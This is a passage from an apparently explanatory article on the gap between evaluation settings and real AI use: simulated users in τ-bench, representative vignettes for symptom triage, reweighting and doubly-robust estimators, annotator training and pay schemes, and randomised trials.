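If people showed frustration in 20 per cent of conversations and a simulator in 5 per cent, the similarity score would be 40. Zhou and colleagues averaged such scores within four areas of behaviour. They then combined the four averages with measures of whether the agent succeeded about as often with the simulator as with people, and whether the simulator rated conversations as people did.

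| | Best simulator overall (DeepSeek-V3.1) | People compared with other people |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| Sharing information | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| Asking for clarification | 74.5 | 88.0 |
| Reacting to errors | 87.6 | 93.5 |
| Rating the conversation | 74.3 | 97.4 |
| Overall score | 76.0 | 92.7 |

The scores compare overall rates, so they could miss some of the difference in variety between simulated and real users. A simulator in which every user is mildly impatient might score as well as a real population in which most people are calm and a few are furious, although the real population would be a harder test for an agent.

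More capable language models were not reliably better simulators, except within OpenAI's GPT series. Four models trained specifically to imitate users or other people did worse than most general-purpose models, with scores between 46.9 and 67.2. These four were small, so their size may explain the result, rather than their training. Simulators were also poor substitutes for human judges. GPT-5.1, for instance, overrated how human the agent seemed by 55 per cent of the rating scale.

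Seshadri and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Lost in Simulation*, another 2026 study of τ-bench, which had participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The same agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the user, enough to reverse the order of two closely matched agents. The simulators also matched some groups of people better than others, and did particularly badly for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

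An agent trained with such simulators could learn bad habits. If simulated users always provide their order number at once, the agent may not learn how to help someone who can't find it. If they never object to mistakes, it gets no practice in recovering when a user does object. Simulated users can still be good enough for some purposes. For example, the simulated shopper that Liang and colleagues used in training only had to notice whether a product met a requirement, and didn't need to show realistic frustration.

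### The people were playing customers too

The human participants in both τ-bench studies also worked from assigned tasks. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, a crowdworker received instructions to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle and rules for playing the role, but wouldn't take the flight or pay for it.

This was a sensible way to compare people with simulators, because both had the same information and goal. But it means that the human score of 92.7 measures how closely one group of people playing customers resembled another. A simulator could reach that score and still differ from actual customers in any way the role-players did.

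Unlike the role-players, real customers aren't given a paragraph describing what they want. They may not know which ticket they bought, may change their minds when they hear the price, or may be writing from an airport after missing a connection. They can also give up, whereas a crowdworker has to finish the task to be paid. These differences would mostly make real customers less orderly than the role-players, who were already less orderly than the simulators. The gap between the agent's performance with simulated users and with real customers is therefore probably larger than the gap between simulated users and role-players, although neither study measured how often real customers would have given up.

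## How can the gap be measured and narrowed?

Most comparisons between artificial settings and real use, such as the one between Chatbot Arena and Copilot Arena, change several things at once. To isolate the effect of the setting, researchers would need to have the same people judge the same cases in both settings.

### The same people and cases in two settings

To test whether programmers choose code differently when they annotate, researchers could take tasks from the programmers' own to-do lists and prepare two AI-written solutions to each. Each programmer would choose between each pair twice, once in their own editor, where the chosen code goes into their project, and once on an annotation page. If they picked the longer solution 60 per cent of the time on the page and 50 per cent in the editor, differences in people or tasks couldn't explain the gap.

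Researchers who compare the same person's choices in two settings should randomize which setting comes first, because the first choice can affect the second. A programmer who has already used one solution knows whether it worked, and people in the bargaining experiments by Treiman and colleagues kept rejecting unfair offers more often days after they stopped training an AI. With a random order, researchers can check for such effects by looking at first choices alone.

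People also change their minds at random. These changes go in both directions, so they don't create a shift towards longer code, but they make a real shift harder to detect. When people repeated chatbot comparisons after three days, a third of their choices changed. At that rate, researchers would need roughly 1,000 tasks, each judged twice, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a five-percentage-point shift. With different people and tasks in each setting, they would need about 3,100 judgements instead of 2,000.

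*Radiologist Self-training* partly matches this design. In that study, 335 Australian radiologists read the same sets of test mammograms either at workshops or in their own clinics, and overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two groups. But the analysis counted only a radiologist's first reading of each set, so it didn't compare the same person on the same set in both places. Both settings also used test cases, so the study can't show whether radiologists read differently when a patient is waiting for the result.

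A full paired study is hard to run mainly because one of the settings has to be real. Researchers must store and show again people's actual requests, which may contain an employer's code or a relative's diagnosis. They also need consent, and asking for it tells people that their choices are being studied, which may make them behave a little less naturally. Researchers can't make a busy programmer choose between two solutions, so the data will leave out some of the moments when people were under the most pressure.

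### Sampling situations as well as people

Developers can also make the cases in their data more like those in deployment, for example by using Brunswik's representative design. As *Keep it real* recounts, Brunswik accused psychologists of a "double standard" because they sampled people to generalise to a population but picked the tasks by hand. According to Holleman and colleagues, researchers using his method first specify the conditions they want to generalise to, and then how the experiment represents them.

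The developer of a coding assistant might draw requests at random from all those that professional programmers made in a given month. The usual alternative is to write prompts in which length, topic and difficulty vary independently. That makes it easier to measure the effect of each feature, but it breaks up combinations that occur in real use. In medicine, for example, chest pain and shortness of breath probably mean a heart attack in an 85-year-old but a panic attack in a 20-year-old. A set of cases that paired every symptom with every age equally often would include many kinds of patients that doctors rarely see.

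Kopka, Napierala and colleagues (2024), in *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes*, developed new cases for testing how well people and software judge whether symptoms need emergency care, a doctor's appointment or no treatment. Researchers had mostly used 45 cases that clinicians wrote, partly from textbooks. Kopka and colleagues instead drew posts at random from a Reddit forum where people describe their symptoms to doctors, until they had 45 cases with the same mix of symptoms that users typically enter into a symptom-checking app. Two doctors then decided the right level of care for each case.

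| Average accuracy | Clinicians' cases | Cases from real posts |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 60.9% | 62.4% |
| 12 symptom-checking apps | 48.9% | 67.8% |
| Five language models | 57.8% | 67.6% |

The public's average accuracy was almost the same on both sets of cases, but they made different mistakes. They recognised 79 per cent of emergencies in the real posts, compared with 68 per cent in the clinicians' cases, but only 35 per cent of problems that needed no treatment, compared with 47 per cent. A developer who relied on the clinicians' cases might build a tool to help people spot emergencies, when they need more help deciding to stay at home.

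The rankings also changed. The app that did best on the clinicians' cases came seventh on the real posts, and Llama 2 rose from last of the five language models to second. But the five models scored within 3.4 points of one another on the real posts, and with only 45 cases, their order could easily be due to chance. The results for apps and the public on the clinicians' cases came from earlier studies, so the apps may have improved before they were tested on the real posts. The comparison for language models avoids this problem because Kopka and colleagues tested them on both sets within two days.

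Even this sample wasn't fully representative. Kopka and colleagues first removed posts of more than 1,000 characters, then reviewed 526 others and rejected 423 for reasons such as including a picture or giving too little detail. Real users send pictures and long messages too. The circumstances were also still artificial, because the people judging the cases didn't have the symptoms and earned two cents for each correct answer.

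A random sample of real cases will contain few rare ones, and some rare cases are among the most dangerous. Kopka and colleagues recommend studying rare cases separately. A developer could also collect extra examples of them and give each one less weight when calculating averages.

### Reweighting the cases

Reweighting corrects for a difference between the mix of cases in the data and the mix in deployment. The developer divides the cases into kinds, finds how often people prefer answer A for each kind, and averages those rates using deployment's mix:

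estimated share preferring A = Σ q(k) r(k)

Here q(k) is the share of deployment cases of kind k, and r(k) is the share of comparisons of that kind in which annotators preferred A.

Suppose two models, A and B, write code, and annotators prefer A's answer in 70 per cent of short tasks and 40 per cent of long ones. If 80 per cent of the collected tasks are short, A wins 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 40 = 64 per cent of the comparisons. But if only 30 per cent of tasks in deployment are short, A's estimated win rate there is 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 40 = 49 per cent, slightly behind B.

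Reweighting takes little work, since the developer needs only a count of each kind of task in deployment, but it makes the estimate less precise. In this example, each long task counts more than nine times as much as each short one. With 1,000 comparisons, the margin of error rises from about three points to about five, so the developer couldn't be confident that B was really ahead. Collecting comparisons with the same mix of tasks as in deployment would have kept the margin at about three points.

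The formula also assumes that r(k) is the same in both settings. Suppose users doing their own work choose A in only 55 per cent of short tasks, perhaps because its longer explanations get in their way. The true figure is then 0.3 × 55 + 0.7 × 40 = 44.5 per cent. Reweighting still gives 49, because it corrects covariate shift but not concept shift.

A small paired study could provide the missing correction. If people judged 200 short tasks in both settings and chose A 15 points less often in their own work, the developer could subtract 15 points from the annotators' 70 per cent. That shift would have a margin of error of about eight points, again assuming that a third of choices change. Because short tasks make up only 30 per cent of deployment, this would add only two or three points of uncertainty to the overall figure. The developer could therefore still get most of the data from annotators,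 as long as it checked each common kind of task in real use.

### When the raters are unrepresentative

Reweighting by hand becomes impractical when the developer has to account for raters' ages, backgrounds and expertise as well as the content of each conversation. Some raters also drop out, or fail attention checks, more often than others. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a method that handles both problems and also uses ratings from an AI. They ask a language model to rate each answer as if it were a person with certain characteristics, and then train a second model to predict human ratings from the AI's rating, the content and the rater's details. In simplified form:

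estimate = average prediction for deployment + weighted average of (human rating − prediction)

The first part covers deployment, where no human ratings exist. The second uses the collected human ratings to correct the predictions. Each rating's weight is the frequency of that type of rater and content in deployment relative to the collected data, divided by the probability that such a rater finishes the rating.

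In the coding example, suppose the model predicts that people will prefer A in 75 per cent of short tasks and 50 per cent of long ones. The first part is 0.3 × 75 + 0.7 × 50 = 57.5. The predictions are 5 points too high for short tasks and 10 points too high for long ones, so the second part is 0.3 × (−5) + 0.7 × (−10) = −8.5, which brings the estimate to 49. If the predictions had been right, the second part would have been zero even with the wrong weights. Statisticians call the method "doubly robust" because it needs only one of the two models to be good. If both are a little wrong, the estimate's error depends on the product of their errors, so it is usually small. For instance, if the developer also thought that half of deployment's tasks were short when calculating the correction, the estimate would be 50, one point too high.

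Guerdan and colleagues tested the method with simulated shifts in raters and content. Their 95 per cent confidence intervals, which should contain the true value 95 per cent of the time, contained it 93 per cent of the time for conversations from PRISM and 86 per cent for DICES, a dataset of safety ratings. For the best existing method they tested, the figures were 66 and 40 per cent, and intervals based on a plain average of the collected ratings never contained the true value.

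The method relies on several assumptions:

- Every sort of rater and content in deployment also appears in the collected data.
- Every sort has some chance of receiving a finished rating.
- People who drop out would have given the same ratings, on average, as people with the same recorded characteristics who stayed.
- People with the same characteristics rate the same content alike in both settings.

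The last assumption rules out concept shift. The tests couldn't show what happens when that assumption is false, because the DICES ratings all came from the same annotation project and GPT-5 supplied the "human" ratings for PRISM. If users actually choose A in 55 per cent of short tasks, the method will still give 49 per cent, with a confidence interval that makes the answer look more trustworthy than it is. The method also raises privacy concerns, because the developer needs real conversations from deployment and details such as the age and race of both raters and users.

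### Training annotators to suit the algorithm

Statistical corrections can't recover what the original question failed to capture, so some researchers change how they collect the data. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people's answers fit the assumptions of the algorithm that learns from them. Their participants compared clips of the coin-collecting driving game. An algorithm might assume that people prefer the clip with more points, or the one with less "regret", which is how far the car's decisions fell short of the best available:

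P(clip 1 preferred) = σ(points₁ − points₂)

P(clip 1 preferred) = σ(regret₂ − regret₁)

Judging a car's decisions and counting its points can give different results, for example when the car picks up a coin and then drives away from its goal. If people judge the decisions but the algorithm assumes they are counting points, it will learn that driving away was good.

The researchers first showed 39 people each clip's points and 43 others its regret. Both groups' choices fitted the corresponding formula better than those of 42 people who saw neither. This was only a proof of concept, because a developer who could calculate those numbers would already know what to reward. In a more practical experiment, they taught people to work out points or regret themselves and gave them practice with feedback. With ten people in each group, both kinds of training again made choices fit the corresponding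 formula better.

The results were less consistent when people who had trained on the driving game judged clips from a new game with a spaceship and different scoring. Those who had learned to count points still did so, but training in regret had no detectable effect. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, since calculating regret is hard and the regret group reported more trouble concentrating. Untrained people's choices also fitted the regret formula fairly well, which left less room for training to improve the fit.

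Rewording the question takes little effort, but its effects are harder to control. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved people towards counting points, while asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect. In a version of the game with an element of chance, one question was meant to make people consider where the car ended up, but it produced a statistically significant shift towards regret instead. All these results are less certain than their p-values suggest, because the tests treated every choice as an independent observation, although each group's choices came from only nine or ten people.

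A more basic objection is that training annotators may make their answers more consistent without making them better reflect what users want. Suppose a developer trains annotators to judge a coding agent only by how quickly it gets a program running. The annotators will agree with one another more often, and the reward model will predict their choices better. But users who have to maintain the program next year may prefer a slower agent that writes cleaner code.

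Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they aren't trying to change what people want, only how they express it. That is reasonable in their experiments, because they taught everyone the scoring and could check whether the algorithm recovered it. Even so, training people to count points in the driving game made their answers fit the formula better, but the algorithm learned worse rewards from those answers than from untrained people's. In the spaceship game, training in regret didn't improve the fit but did lead to better rewards. People using an AI for their own work have no table of points, so a developer can't easily tell whether training has clarified their preferences or replaced them.

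It may be safer to ask several questions and keep the answers separate, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest as future work. For example, people would say that winning a lottery is better than losing it if asked about outcomes, but that buying the ticket was a mistake if asked about decisions. An algorithm could learn from both answers if each were labeled with its question.

### Paying annotators to take care

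Annotators who earn the same whatever they choose have little reason to read carefully. Liu and colleagues studied how a company could pay annotators for care it can't observe directly. An expert could check a sample of each annotator's work, but people often disagree about which answer is better, so a single disagreement is weak evidence of carelessness. On three of the four preference datasets, an expert would need to check between 100 and 500 choices per annotator to tell careful work from careless work reasonably well. For an annotator who makes 1,000 choices a week, that is so much checking that the company might do just as well to pay the expert to annotate instead.

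Liu and colleagues prefer to repeat some questions and check whether annotators give consistent answers. The company hiring them can then pay a fixed bonus to anyone whose consistency score is above a threshold, or raise pay steadily with the score. Both schemes leave the company worse off than if it could directly see how careful annotators were, but the loss shrinks as it checks more answers. In their model, checking four times as many answers cuts the loss to about a quarter with steadily rising pay, but only to a little under half with a fixed bonus.

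The model assumes that careless annotators choose at random. A real one might always pick the longer answer, which takes no effort and would earn a perfect score for consistency. The payment scheme would then reward a systematic error, which more data can't remove. Expert checks would catch this more often, but they encourage annotators to guess what the expert likes.

Neither scheme gives annotators a stake in whether the answer is useful. For some tasks, a developer could have annotators use the answer they chose, for example to fix a program, and pay them according to whether the program then worked. This would bring their incentives closer to a user's, much as hindsight ratings do for shoppers. But it would be slow and expensive, and it wouldn't work for tasks like writing a letter of condolence, where success is hard to score.

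### Randomised trials

A developer may care more about whether the resulting AI helps people than about whether annotators and users make the same choices. To test whether it helps, the developer could train one assistant on annotators' choices and another on choices from real work, give each to randomly selected users, and measure what they accomplish. Meta's A/B tests used this design but measured engagement rather than what users accomplished.

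*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines for trials that compare people with and without access to an AI, and most would also suit a comparison of two assistants. It recommends that researchers choose one main outcome in advance, keep the AI's version fixed, make the interfaces identical apart from the AI, and state which people, tasks and settings the results apply to. It also warns about convenience samples and short artificial tasks, which can give a trial the same problem as the data it is meant to check. Random assignment shows that the assistant caused a difference among the people in the trial, but not that it would do so elsewhere.

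Following the guidelines would make trials larger and more expensive. For new claims, the guidelines recommend a significance threshold of p < 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, a trial would then need about 600 people instead of 350. Testing whether the effect differs between groups, such as novices and experts, would take about four times as many people, or 2,400, by the guidelines' rule of thumb. Nobody has yet tested whether studies that follow the guidelines are more reliable.

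Some of the recommended controls would also make a trial less like ordinary use. The guidelines suggest activity logs, browser extensions and screen recordings, with participants' informed consent, to check that people use the assistant they were given and no other. They also warn that people may behave differently because they know they are in a study or because the tool is new. A longer trial would let the novelty wear off, but the recordings would capture more of people's private work, and the assistant might be out of date before the results were ready.
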